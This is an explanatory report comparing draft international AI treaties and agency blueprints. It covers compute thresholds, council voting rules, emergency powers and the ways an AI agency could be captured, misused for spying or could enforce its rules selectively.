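# Safeguards Against Abuse in Draft AI Treaties and Agency Blueprints

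## The drafts and what abuse by an AI agency would mean

An international AI agency is a proposed organisation of states that would hold legal powers over the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have written draft treaties and blueprints for such bodies. Some of these bodies would cap the computing power a developer may use to train an AI system. Others would inspect data centres, certify national regulators, or run a shared laboratory for the most advanced systems. Many of the writers want to stop anyone from building *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI that surpasses people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks, because they expect its makers to lose control of it.

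An agency able to halt a superpower's AI programme could also be misused to shield one country's companies from competition or pass another country's industrial secrets abroad. The more detailed drafts therefore include rules that restrain the agency itself, on matters such as votes, inspections and budgets. Nobody has tried these rules on AI, but older international organisations have operated under similar ones for decades.

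The drafters had one of those organisations, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in mind from the start. In spring 2023 the OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, as Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick recount in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea, and detailed proposals followed within months.

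### The eight documents

Tolga Bilge wrote the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes its two main organs, an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Only the laboratory could develop models above a certain size, and it would also research alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls on governments to create much the same two institutions.

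*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, leaving each state to regulate its own firms. Certified states would bar imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold specialised chips from those states. The proposal excludes military and intelligence systems, and it leaves open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership.

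The first complete treaty text, the "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" (the 2023 compute-cap treaty for short), appeared in November 2023. Miotti (2023) published it in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* while at the AI company Conjecture; Scholefield and colleagues credit Akash Wasil as co-author. Its fourteen articles draw on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and TAISC. The treaty creates no agency, though it is often grouped with agency proposals. Under Article VI, states promise only to negotiate one in good faith. That future agency would verify compliance, research very powerful AI, adjust the treaty's limits, and perhaps lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. The treaty provides no council, director or budget for an agency with such large powers.

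*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, is a policy plan in three phases. In the first, governments would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build international institutions meant to survive geopolitical rivalry, and in the third, scientists would work out how to keep transformative AI under human control. The plan includes a multinational development body called GUARD.

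*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes the type of treaty used for climate change. Under such a treaty, states first agree on broad aims and then negotiate detailed duties in later agreements called protocols. A protocol on AI risk could establish a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a joint laboratory and a mechanism to settle disputes.

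The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, first proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine in 2024 (Barten, 2025, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*). Scholefield and colleagues set out a fuller version the next year. It relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the member states would have to pause its development. An international inspectorate is optional, but the paper recommends one, mainly to reduce suspicion between states.

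The last two documents come from people at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft establishes an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council, and a Technical Secretariat under a director-general. It takes this structure from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

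Two months later, MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), set out what amounts to a second design. It relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, whose governments form the initial Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) that coordinates restrictions and verification. Its aim is nearly the same as that of the September design, but it puts far fewer states in charge.

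Only three of the eight, the 2023 compute-cap treaty and the two MIRI drafts, are complete treaty texts. Miotti's own reference list labels TAISC a "Treaty Blueprint", and the remaining four are outlines or lists of provisions. One can therefore infer more from a missing safeguard in a full text than in an outline. If a full text gives an agency inspectors but has no rule on what they may copy, the drafters either rejected such a rule or overlooked it. An outline may lack the rule because its drafters left the matter for later, as framework conventions do by design.

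Even the full texts need a charitable reading. The September 2025 MIRI draft says its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and it presents its articles as an illustration. It leaves most annexes unwritten, and its drafters expect governments to spread the contents over several treaties. The draft cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for such omissions, since that treaty does not contain the details of nuclear inspections, which the IAEA settled with each country separately.

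### Compute thresholds

Most of the drafts use the amount of arithmetic in an AI system's training to determine whether it is regulated. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, called its *weights*, to improve its outputs. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. A *compute threshold* is a total number of FLOP above which a treaty bans the training run or requires that it be monitored.

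In the November 2025 MIRI draft, the coalition prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Developers need approval and must accept monitoring for training between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24. Anyone may train freely below 10^22. Article IV of the September draft uses the same two figures. That draft rates Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 990 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one H100 would take about four months to reach 10^22 FLOP and about 32 years to reach 10^24.

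The same draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 such chips without monitoring. By the same arithmetic, such a cluster would cross the lower line in about a week and the upper one in two years, or longer in practice, since chips rarely run at full speed. The stated reason for the chip limit is that it makes an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be feasible. That reasoning holds for the ban but not for the monitored band, where a small cluster could complete an unapproved run in days or weeks.

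Other drafters drew the lines elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues supply the figures for TAISC.

| Draft | Where control begins | Where prohibition begins |
|---|---|---|
| TAISC | 10^23 FLOP, joint laboratory only | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, as an example | No ban; states license developers |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | 10^21 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | "Higher-risk" AI, no figure | "Extreme risk" AI, no figure |
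| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Safety institutes choose the figure | No fixed line; a pause if risk is unacceptable |
| Both MIRI drafts | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |

The limits in the MIRI drafts would forbid companies from repeating training runs they had completed by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

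Drafters favour limits on compute because it is physical. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, data centres are hard to hide, and operations can be counted. More training compute also tends to produce a more capable system. But this relationship is statistical, and it shifts as algorithms improve. Developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a threshold that looks strict this year becomes loose within a few years, and someone has to keep lowering it. In the 2023 compute-cap treaty, states meet at least once a year to review the ban line, and the future agency would take over adjusting it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think a threshold may need revision every couple of months. Parliaments don't ratify treaty amendments that quickly, so whoever runs the agency ends up deciding, repeatedly and at short notice, what AI companies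 worldwide may do.

Definitions are similarly important. Miotti counts only 32-bit operations as FLOP. Developers now do most of their training in formats of 16 bits or fewer, which would barely count under a literal reading of his text. The September 2025 MIRI draft closes this gap by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. An official with the power to interpret such a clause can bring a company under the ban or exempt it without changing the FLOP threshold.

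### Five kinds of abuse

The early literature describes several distinct ways an AI agency could go wrong, and a rule that guards against one may do nothing about another. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO's board designed so that nobody can use the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. They add that preventing states from using a monitoring body to obtain leading laboratories' technology will require special care. Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own agreement that verification may leak sensitive information and that the agreement opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does.

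*Capture* is control of an agency by one state, bloc or industry for its own ends. For example, former employees of a chip company could fill the agency's technical staff and write a definition of "AI chip" that excludes the company's next product. A state can capture an agency without breaking any rule if it wins enough votes, pays enough of the budget or places enough of its citizens in senior posts.

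*Growth of powers beyond the mandate* would occur if, for example, a body created to prevent superintelligence began to license hospital software. The MIRI drafters concede that the definition of AI in their September 2025 draft is possibly too broad and needs work to make clear that it excludes spellcheckers. More seriously, their list of "dangerous AI activities" is open-ended, because the ISIA may elaborate and modify it through its own activities. The draft also defines any AI development that exceeds the treaty's limits without the agency's authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. A fixed list would invite developers to find a technique that is not on it, but the current wording allows the agency's reach to expand without a new treaty.

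*Misuse of inspections for spying* could happen if an inspector checking a data centre for illegal training runs copied a company's model weights. A foreign government with the weights could run the system without paying to train it. Inspectors in most industries see things worth stealing, but a trained AI model is unusual because the entire product fits on storage devices. The IAIO plan reduces this risk by having domestic regulators deal with the firms, although small states could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them.

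*Selective enforcement* means applying the same rule strictly to some states and loosely to others. An agency might order an immediate halt at an Indian data centre but only exchange letters with the United States about an identical one there. Exceptions are an obvious way to do this. Article IV of the September draft lets the Executive Council approve exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, including some for training above the 10^24 threshold. The council needs this flexibility to avoid unreasonable results, but it could also use it to favour some states.

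The fifth kind, *seizure of the AI the body controls*, has no close parallel in trade or nuclear inspection. For example, the host country's army could occupy a joint laboratory and take over the most capable AI system in the world. The danger is greatest under TAISC, *A Narrow Path* and the CIGI convention, which would all concentrate advanced development in a joint frontier project and forbid it elsewhere. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international research institute. The MIRI drafts contain no such laboratory either, but Scher and colleagues would consolidate the world's AI chips in monitored facilities. A government could seize the facilities on its own soil, though they would be less valuable than a joint laboratory.

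One of these abuses can lead to another. A state that captures an agency will probably also enforce the rules selectively. But even if no state has captured the agency, an inspector can sell secrets, and a well-meaning director can stretch the mandate out of alarm about the next model. Voting rules, on which negotiators usually spend most of their effort, therefore address only some of these abuses.

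### Why the IAEA, the WTO and the EU

The IAEA is an autonomous organisation within the UN system. Governments approved its statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded its role. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. When they find a breach, the agency can refer the matter to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone. The IAEA is the obvious test case for the AI drafts because their drafters keep copying it. The ISIA council's procedures follow those of the IAEA's Board of Governors, and Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe inspections of large data centres as partly analogous to IAEA safeguards. But Trager and colleagues observe that the IAEA is easier to govern because the nuclear powers share an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. In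 AI, the leading powers would be inspecting each other, and each would have a motive to learn what the other's best firms can do. A safeguard that has worked at the IAEA may have worked partly because the strongest members had little reason to attack it.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), based in Geneva, has administered the main rules of world trade since 1995. Its members include both the United States and China. It has almost no inspectors, but it was built around a compulsory dispute procedure, which most arms-control bodies lack. One government can bring a case against another and, if it wins, obtain permission to retaliate. The procedure included an appeals body until December 2019, when that body stopped hearing cases because the United States had blocked appointments to it. The WTO therefore shows what can happen to a written legal check once a powerful member turns against it.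 Its rules also bear directly on the IAIO, which would work through import bans; Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to whether such bans would comply with trade law.

The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 states that have handed a share of their lawmaking to common institutions. The European Commission proposes laws and takes governments to court for breaking them, and the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice bind the members. No other international body has gone so far, so the EU is the best place to see how a central authority's powers grow and what member states can do about it. The comparison is weaker in that EU members are neighbours with a common market and a long habit of obeying one court, while the United States and China share neither the market nor the habit. The EU also has experience with compute thresholds. Its AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more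 than 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, and Scholefield and colleagues note that legislators left revision of the threshold to the EU's AI Office.

### Official diplomacy in 2026

Governments have concluded one binding international treaty on AI, which differs in kind from the eight drafts. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). The convention obliges states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the Council of Europe notes that countries outside Europe may join. It sets no compute threshold and creates no inspectorate.

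Existing AI initiatives include summits, safety institutes and sets of principles. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues reported a common complaint among researchers that many of these initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. The complaint still applied in October 2026, when no state had adopted any of the eight drafts and no worldwide body could forbid a training run or send inspectors into a data centre. The European Commission comes closest because it supervises the companies that offer large models in the EU, but its authority is limited to that market.

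Opinions differ on whether a stronger body is likely. Klein and Patrick's Carnegie Endowment paper predicts a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead of one central agency. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and propose to reach it in stages.

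## Seats and votes on the governing council

International agencies leave most decisions to a small governing council because nearly two hundred governments cannot meet every time an inspector needs permission to enter a data centre. Whoever controls the council's votes can use the agency's powers against other states. MIRI's September 2025 draft gives fifteen states one equal vote each, while its November draft starts with two states and gives each a veto.

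### The ISIA's conference and council

*Article III* of If Anyone Builds It's September draft establishes the ISIA, beginning with a conference of all member states. The conference meets at least once a year, and each state has one vote. A majority of the members makes a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. The conference sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects most of the council, but the article does not specify what majority these decisions require. If all 193 UN members joined and the conference decided by simple majority, 97 states would make a quorum and 49 of them could pass a budget.

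The Executive Council has 15 seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The conference elects the other ten by region for two-year terms, half of them each year. The council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. It also oversees the Technical Secretariat, appoints the director-general, and recommends policy and budgets to the conference.

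These numbers match those of the Security Council, which also has five permanent members and ten elected for two years. The UN Charter requires nine votes for a Security Council decision and lets any permanent member veto it unless it is procedural. The ISIA's council follows neither rule. Each of its members has one vote, and none has a veto.

The ten elected seats are less settled, because their division among regions belongs in Annex A, which the drafters have not written. The conference can revise an annex only on the council's recommendation, so a region that wanted more seats would have to persuade the states that benefit from the existing division. Article III also allows a state to win re-election indefinitely, whereas the UN Charter bars elected members of the Security Council from immediate re-election. A rich country could keep a friendly government on the ISIA's council for years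 by trading aid for votes in the conference, where a small island state's vote counts as much as India's.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have no vote on the council, even on the rules for chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes that Taiwan follow the treaty through declarations and formal arrangements instead of signing it, which avoids a quarrel with China over Taiwan's status. The book notes that the IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

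### How few votes can carry a decision

A quorum is two thirds of the council's fifteen members, or ten. The draft is less clear about how many of those ten must agree. One paragraph of Article III requires "a majority" for ordinary decisions without specifying of whom. Under a later paragraph, the council must seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours and then vote, and a majority of members "present and voting" is enough to accept a change. But the notes that accompany the draft in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe a simple majority "of Executive Council members", which more naturally means eight of the fifteen.

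The difference matters whenever seats are empty. The table gives the votes needed under each reading, assuming that nobody who attends abstains.

| Rule | All 15 attend | Only 10 attend |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of those voting | 8 | 6 |
| Majority of all members | 8 | 8 |
| Two thirds of those voting | 10 | 7 |
| Two thirds of all members | 10 | 10 |

If only members present and voting count, six states can order a challenge inspection at a meeting of ten. The five permanent members would then need the support of one elected member, compared with three when everyone attends. Abstentions could reduce the votes needed even further. At the IAEA, whose voting procedures the drafters followed, a state that abstains does not count as voting. If the ISIA adopted the same practice and seven of ten members abstained, two votes to one would be enough to order an inspection.

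If the United States, Britain, France and three elected allies wanted to send inspectors to a Chinese data centre, they could win the vote six to four at a meeting of ten, even if China, Russia and two other states objected. China, Russia and four elected allies could do the same to an American data centre. Article III does not require the inspected state or its accuser to stay out of the vote in either case. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters cite as their model for challenge inspections, excludes both states from its council's vote on whether to stop such an inspection.

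The council needs a two-thirds majority to appoint or recall the director-general and, under Article IV, to exempt activities from the training limits. Blocking such a decision usually takes more than a third of the votes, and the five permanent members have exactly a third. The ten elected members can therefore grant an exemption over the objections of all five, as long as the ten are unanimous and the director-general considers the activity safe. Ten states from different regions will rarely all agree on a question that unites the United States, Russia and China against them. It is more likely that China and Russia would be the only permanent members to oppose an exemption, and at a full meeting they would need four elected members to join them to block it.

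Members can also exploit the quorum of ten. If the five permanent members boycott a meeting, the ten elected members can still approve an inspection with six votes. But if one elected member joins the boycott, only nine are left and the council cannot decide anything. No member has a formal veto, but any six can block a decision by staying away, even though they would lose an ordinary vote by nine to six if they attended.

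The September design protects well against capture by a single state. Without allies, neither the United States nor China could order an inspection or stop one on its own soil. The design protects less well against a disciplined bloc, especially when attendance is poor. A bloc with six reliable votes could repeatedly send inspectors to its rivals while never approving a visit to its own members. Requiring eight votes for every ordinary decision would make this harder and would stop a small meeting from deciding for the whole council. A boycott by six members would still work unless the quorum were also lowered to eight.

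### The IAEA Board as a model

The IAEA's Board of Governors, the model for the ISIA's council, has worked without a veto since the 1950s. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board each year names the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. If any of eight regions has no state among those ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced member. In practice this produces 13 seats. The General Conference elects another 22 members for two years under regional quotas, for a total of 35. A quorum is two thirds of the Board. Most decisions need a majority of those present and voting, but budgets need two thirds.

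The ISIA's voting rules are close to these, but its seats are allocated differently. The 13 states that the Board designates can together block a two-thirds decision, because the other 22 members are two votes short of the 24 needed. The ISIA's five permanent members cannot do the same, because the ten elected members have exactly the ten votes needed. If one of the elected seats became a sixth reserved seat, the six members with reserved seats could together block a two-thirds decision.

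The IAEA reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology instead of naming the holders. The ISIA, by contrast, would seat Britain, France and Russia permanently even if their AI industries fell far behind, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply essential chip components and machinery, would have to campaign for election. A weakness of the IAEA's method is that the sitting Board judges which countries are most advanced, and its members have an obvious interest in the result. But the holders can change without an amendment to the statute.

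The notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies defend the five permanent seats by analogy with the Security Council, whose permanent members were also the five original nuclear-weapon states. The drafters think the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have floundered from the start without those five as central partners. But the treaty took effect in 1970, and China and France did not join until 1992. It lasted its first two decades with only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from that group, which suggests that a treaty needs the two strongest rivals more than it needs all five powers.

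In June 2025 the IAEA's Board, on which no state has a veto, found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against the resolution, which either could have vetoed on the Security Council. The vote is good evidence that a majority can act against a state with powerful supporters, but much weaker evidence that a majority could act against a great power itself, because the facilities in question were Iranian. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspections only by voluntary agreement, and only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The ISIA's council would have to order inspections inside the United States and China over their objections, which the IAEA's Board has never had to do.

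The Board's history also suggests that founders should choose their seats carefully. In 1999 the General Conference approved enlarging the Board from 35 members to 43 once two thirds of member states accepted the change, but by 2025 too few had. States that gain nothing from new seats have little reason to hurry, and the ISIA's five permanent members would have even less reason to give up their seats.

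### A council of two

Article III of the November draft by Scher and colleagues abandons the attempt to balance fifteen states and gives the Executive Council only two members, the United States and China. The only other body it provides is the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which sits under the council; there is no conference of all members. The council approves challenge inspections, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and appoints the CTB's head. It may invite states of its choosing to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but the article gives them no vote.

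All "proactive" decisions of the council require consensus, and any single council member can also veto decisions of the CTB. China or the United States could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own territory, for example in Shenzhen or Texas. The September design would have let a coalition of other states overrule both countries.

In exchange, the November rules prevent any bloc from turning the agency against either founding power. A Western or Chinese bloc could have controlled the September council, so a government that expected to be in the minority would have had good reason not to join. The existing bans also stay in force during a deadlock, because they are obligations in the agreement itself and do not need a council vote to continue.

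But the ban becomes less strict as algorithms improve if the council cannot update it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a system that would have taken nine times as much two years earlier. To slow this trend, the agreement restricts research into better algorithms. If some of that research continues anyway, a member that wants a looser limit need only veto every proposal to lower it.

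The two founders, the United States and China, would verify each other's compliance through their own intelligence services as well as the CTB, which makes a refusal to approve an inspection less damaging between them. If China refused an inspection, the United States would still have its satellites and informants, and it would draw its own conclusions from the refusal. Most other states have no comparable services and would have to rely on a technical body that either founder can overrule.

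### Why the drafters reduced the council, and who loses by it

The drafters had already considered this alternative in the September notes to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They acknowledge that a strong central agency requires a great deal of trust, and that states may doubt its independence from its most powerful members. They suggest that a treaty could begin with a narrow arrangement between the United States and China, which would limit each party's autonomy the least, and bring in other states later. They chose the larger body to illustrate a world in which many governments had recognised the danger and wanted to take part.

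Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, because they lead in AI, and that both will have an outsized say whatever its terms. A small council can also change the rules faster, because fewer states have to agree. The two governments do not trust each other, so the drafters centralise only the few functions they think must be central, such as setting the limits on training and research, and let each side check the rest for itself.

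The argument about speed holds for a council of two but weakens as the council grows. The drafters expect that other states with significant power or influence over AI may join, and each new member would gain a veto. Suppose every member objects to one proposal in ten, independently of the others. Two members would then agree on 81% of proposals, five on 59%, and fifteen on 21%. Real governments do not object at random, but larger councils would still agree less often, which gives the founders a respectable reason to refuse new members. The draft contains no procedure for admitting them. If admission counts as a proactive decision, the United States and China can each refuse any candidate.

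A government can also use a veto to bargain over unrelated matters. The EU requires unanimity for some decisions, including those on its long-term budget. In December 2023 Hungary alone held up a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine, and it agreed in February 2024 only after the other 26 governments had spent weeks persuading it. The November council must adopt the CTB's budget by consensus, so either founder could delay the inspectors' salaries until it won a concession on trade or Taiwan.

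A more serious problem arises when the two founders agree. They could approve repeated challenge inspections in India, for example, and none in California or Guangdong. They could also reject an Indian request for a council seat. India would have no vote to oppose them, and staying outside the agreement would put it at a serious disadvantage, because Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the risk, and add that economic sanctions may apply where other incentives fail. The IAEA's elected members have enough votes to resist the designated ones, but under the November draft, the only check on the two strongest governments is their distrust of each other. That check disappears wherever their interests coincide, as they easily could on keeping third countries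 out of advanced AI.

The drafters' reasoning makes the exclusion harder to defend. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a joint US-Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would fail within a couple of years as the next competitor caught up. The agreement therefore depends on compliance by the states that have no vote. Some may comply anyway because they fear superintelligence or sanctions. But a government with a capable AI industry and no say in the rules also has a motive to build in secret, which the inspection system is meant to prevent.

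Scher and colleagues expect less authoritarian abuse with their agreement than without it, because a private company might otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a reasonable argument for having an agreement, but it doesn't show whether the council should have two seats or fifteen. They also propose multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency to guard against governments misusing their new powers at home. A council of two rival powers gives each some control over the other, but provides very little control on anyone else's behalf.

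### What a representative council would require

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* takes nearly the opposite position. It objects that a small and unrepresentative group of people in high-income countries already makes the decisions about advanced AI. It calls for every decision on global-scale risks to come from a "legitimate and globally representative process". A conference of signatory states would begin the work.

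A later protocol could add a political council with the power to amend the protocol, set the levels of risk at which AI becomes subject to control or prohibition, choose the joint laboratory's priorities and decide on enforcement. The proposal does not specify how many seats the council would have, who would fill them or what majority it would need. The first members might not be representative, because the proposal would let a core group of states adopt the protocol before it applies to everyone. If the countries that now lead in AI formed that group, they could set the risk levels before other countries joined.

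The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* allots no seats either. It aims for institutions that survive geopolitical rivalry, which can conflict with Trager and colleagues' aim of a board that nobody can misuse politically. Giving each great power a veto makes it easier to keep rivals in the organisation, but also lets each of them block decisions to extract concessions.

Even a treaty that relies on AI safety institutes, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, needs a rule for settling disagreements between them. The British institute might judge an American model too dangerous while the American institute disagrees. If a single institute could order a pause, any government that influences its own institute could stall a foreign competitor, but if a majority had to agree, a group of friendly institutes could protect a reckless developer.

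A "representative" decision can mean one supported by most states or by governments representing most people, and the EU requires both. Ministers from the 27 member governments vote on most EU laws. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, a law proposed by the European Commission passes if at least 55% of the states support it, currently 15, and those states contain at least 65% of the EU's population. A group of states with more than 35% of the population can block a law only if it includes at least four states.

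This *double majority* protects large and small states from each other. The 15 least populous members have only about 14% of the EU's people, so they cannot outvote the rest. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half, yet they cannot block a law without a fourth state. The EU also calculates both percentages from all its members, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. A handful of governments therefore cannot pass a law at a poorly attended meeting, as they could on the ISIA's council.

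Population would be a poor second measure for an AI agency. India and China together have about 35% of the world's people, while the United States has about 4%. Under the EU's formula, India and China could probably block any decision with two partners, whereas the United States would have little voting power despite its lead in AI. A measure based on each country's AI chips would instead give the most votes to the states that the agency most needs to restrain. Votes weighted by investment, an idea from plans for joint AI laboratories, would favour much the same states.

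Negotiators could instead apply the double majority to the ISIA's two classes of member, so that a decision would need three of the five permanent members and six of the ten elected ones. Neither the United States and China together nor all five permanent members could then impose a rule on the rest. The elected members could not send inspectors to a great power without the support of at least three permanent members. But the United States and China could still be outvoted when they agreed, and Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests. Each additional protection for the other members makes the agreement less attractive to the United States and China, and it needs both to take part.

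## Limits on what the agency can decide alone

A council can restrain an agency only on decisions that reach it. Both MIRI drafts let the director-general or the technical staff make many decisions first, including where to set the training limits, which training runs may start, and what research counts as dangerous. Some of these decisions expire, some need a vote, and a few have no clear check.

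### Thirty days without a vote

Under the September draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the director-general normally proposes technical changes and the council approves them by majority. But where "inaction poses a security risk", Article III lets the director-general immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The November draft by Scher and colleagues has nearly the same clause. In both drafts, the director-general alone judges whether a risk exists and need not publish reasons. The clauses cover "changes" in general, so a director-general could use them to raise a limit as well as lower it.

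Suppose the director-general lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on day 0. A group of hospitals is training a diagnostic model on 200 H100 chips, in a run planned to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The hospitals reported the run, obtained approval, and started ten days earlier. At the chip speed the drafters assume, the whole run would take 29 days, and it has already used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The run is now illegal, because Article IV obliges the hospitals' government to report and halt any run above the threshold and makes no exception for runs that began lawfully.

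Under the September draft, the hospitals now wait for the council. A majority can extend the order indefinitely. If the majority votes no, or if six of the fifteen members stay away and leave the council without a quorum, the limit returns to 10^24 on day 31. This default is sensible because it requires the director-general to win support for the order, rather than requiring opponents to organise against it. But the hospitals' run could stay halted even then, since Article IV requires the ISIA's approval to resume it. It is also unclear whether the council could cancel the order before day 30.

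In the November draft, each council member can veto decisions of the CTB, and according to the accompanying notes, this includes its rapid decisions. The United States or China could therefore probably cancel the order on day 1. However, the emergency clause mentions the veto only for approval after thirty days, so a director-general could argue that no member can veto the order before then. On either reading, the limit returns to 10^24 on day 31 unless both governments agree to keep the lower one.

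Neither draft stops the director-general from reissuing the same order on day 31. The September design requires two thirds of the votes to remove the director-general, so if eight or nine of the fifteen members object, they can refuse to extend every order but cannot dismiss the person who keeps issuing them. They could try to forbid the next order under the council's general power of oversight, but Article III does not specify whether that instruction would be binding. The problem is smaller in the November design if either founder can veto each new order on the day it is issued.

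Brazil had this problem with a very similar rule. Its 1988 constitution let the president issue provisional measures that lapsed after thirty days unless Congress turned them into law. Presidents routinely reissued these measures, some for years, until a 2001 constitutional amendment banned reissuing a rejected or expired measure within the same annual session of Congress. The MIRI drafts could add the same ban in one sentence.

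An emergency order can also create pressure for another. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that may go unmonitored, needs about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 73 days to reach 10^23. If an order lowered the training limit to 10^23, the director-general would have to cut the cluster limit to one or two chips to restore the two-year delay, which would bring many more owners under monitoring. The drafters expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, so the agency could enforce the new cluster limit only against the owners it happened to find.

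### When a number becomes a new treaty

Under Article XIV of the September draft, the Technical Secretariat can make technical changes to definitions and methods if a majority of the council approves, but "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles, or to voting procedures, need an amendment. A third of the member states must support an amendment before the others consider it, and a single state can then defeat it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days.

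The drafters say they made amendments difficult partly to resist "short-term pressures to relax thresholds". But a council majority can change the thresholds without an amendment, so that difficulty does not protect them. The draft also sets no minimum or maximum for them. If the council lowered the ban's threshold to 10^18 FLOP, one H100 would reach it in about 17 minutes, and a student project could break the treaty. A government could argue that such a change revises the treaty's purpose, but Article XIV does not specify who would decide.

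The November draft weakens the distinction further, because the same two governments control both procedures. The United States and China can adopt any amendment by consensus. They must circulate it to the other members with an explanation, and those members may submit recommendations, which the council can ignore. The other members can object or leave, but they have no vote, so a country that joined to stop superintelligence could later be bound by wider duties that it never accepted.

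### Approving a training run

The September draft requires states to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts. The state must supply the training code and an estimate of the computation, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. Article IV lets the ISIA deny a run if the staff do not get sufficient access to the data, although the drafters' notes describe the procedure as reporting without approval. The article lists no other grounds for refusal and does not state whether there can be any.

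If the ISIA does not respond within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. This rule protects developers from an agency that is slow or understaffed, but the agency can extend the deadline by giving notice that it needs more time. The draft does not limit the length or number of these extensions. The ISIA could clear an American company's run in a week and postpone an Indian competitor's for a year without refusing it.

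States may appeal "excessive delays" to the director-general or the council. The director-general is in charge of the staff responsible for the delay, and the council includes governments whose companies may benefit from it. A developer cannot appeal directly, so a company out of favour with its government has little hope of an appeal. The clause covers only delays, so a state contesting an outright refusal would have to use the general dispute procedure, in which the council also decides.

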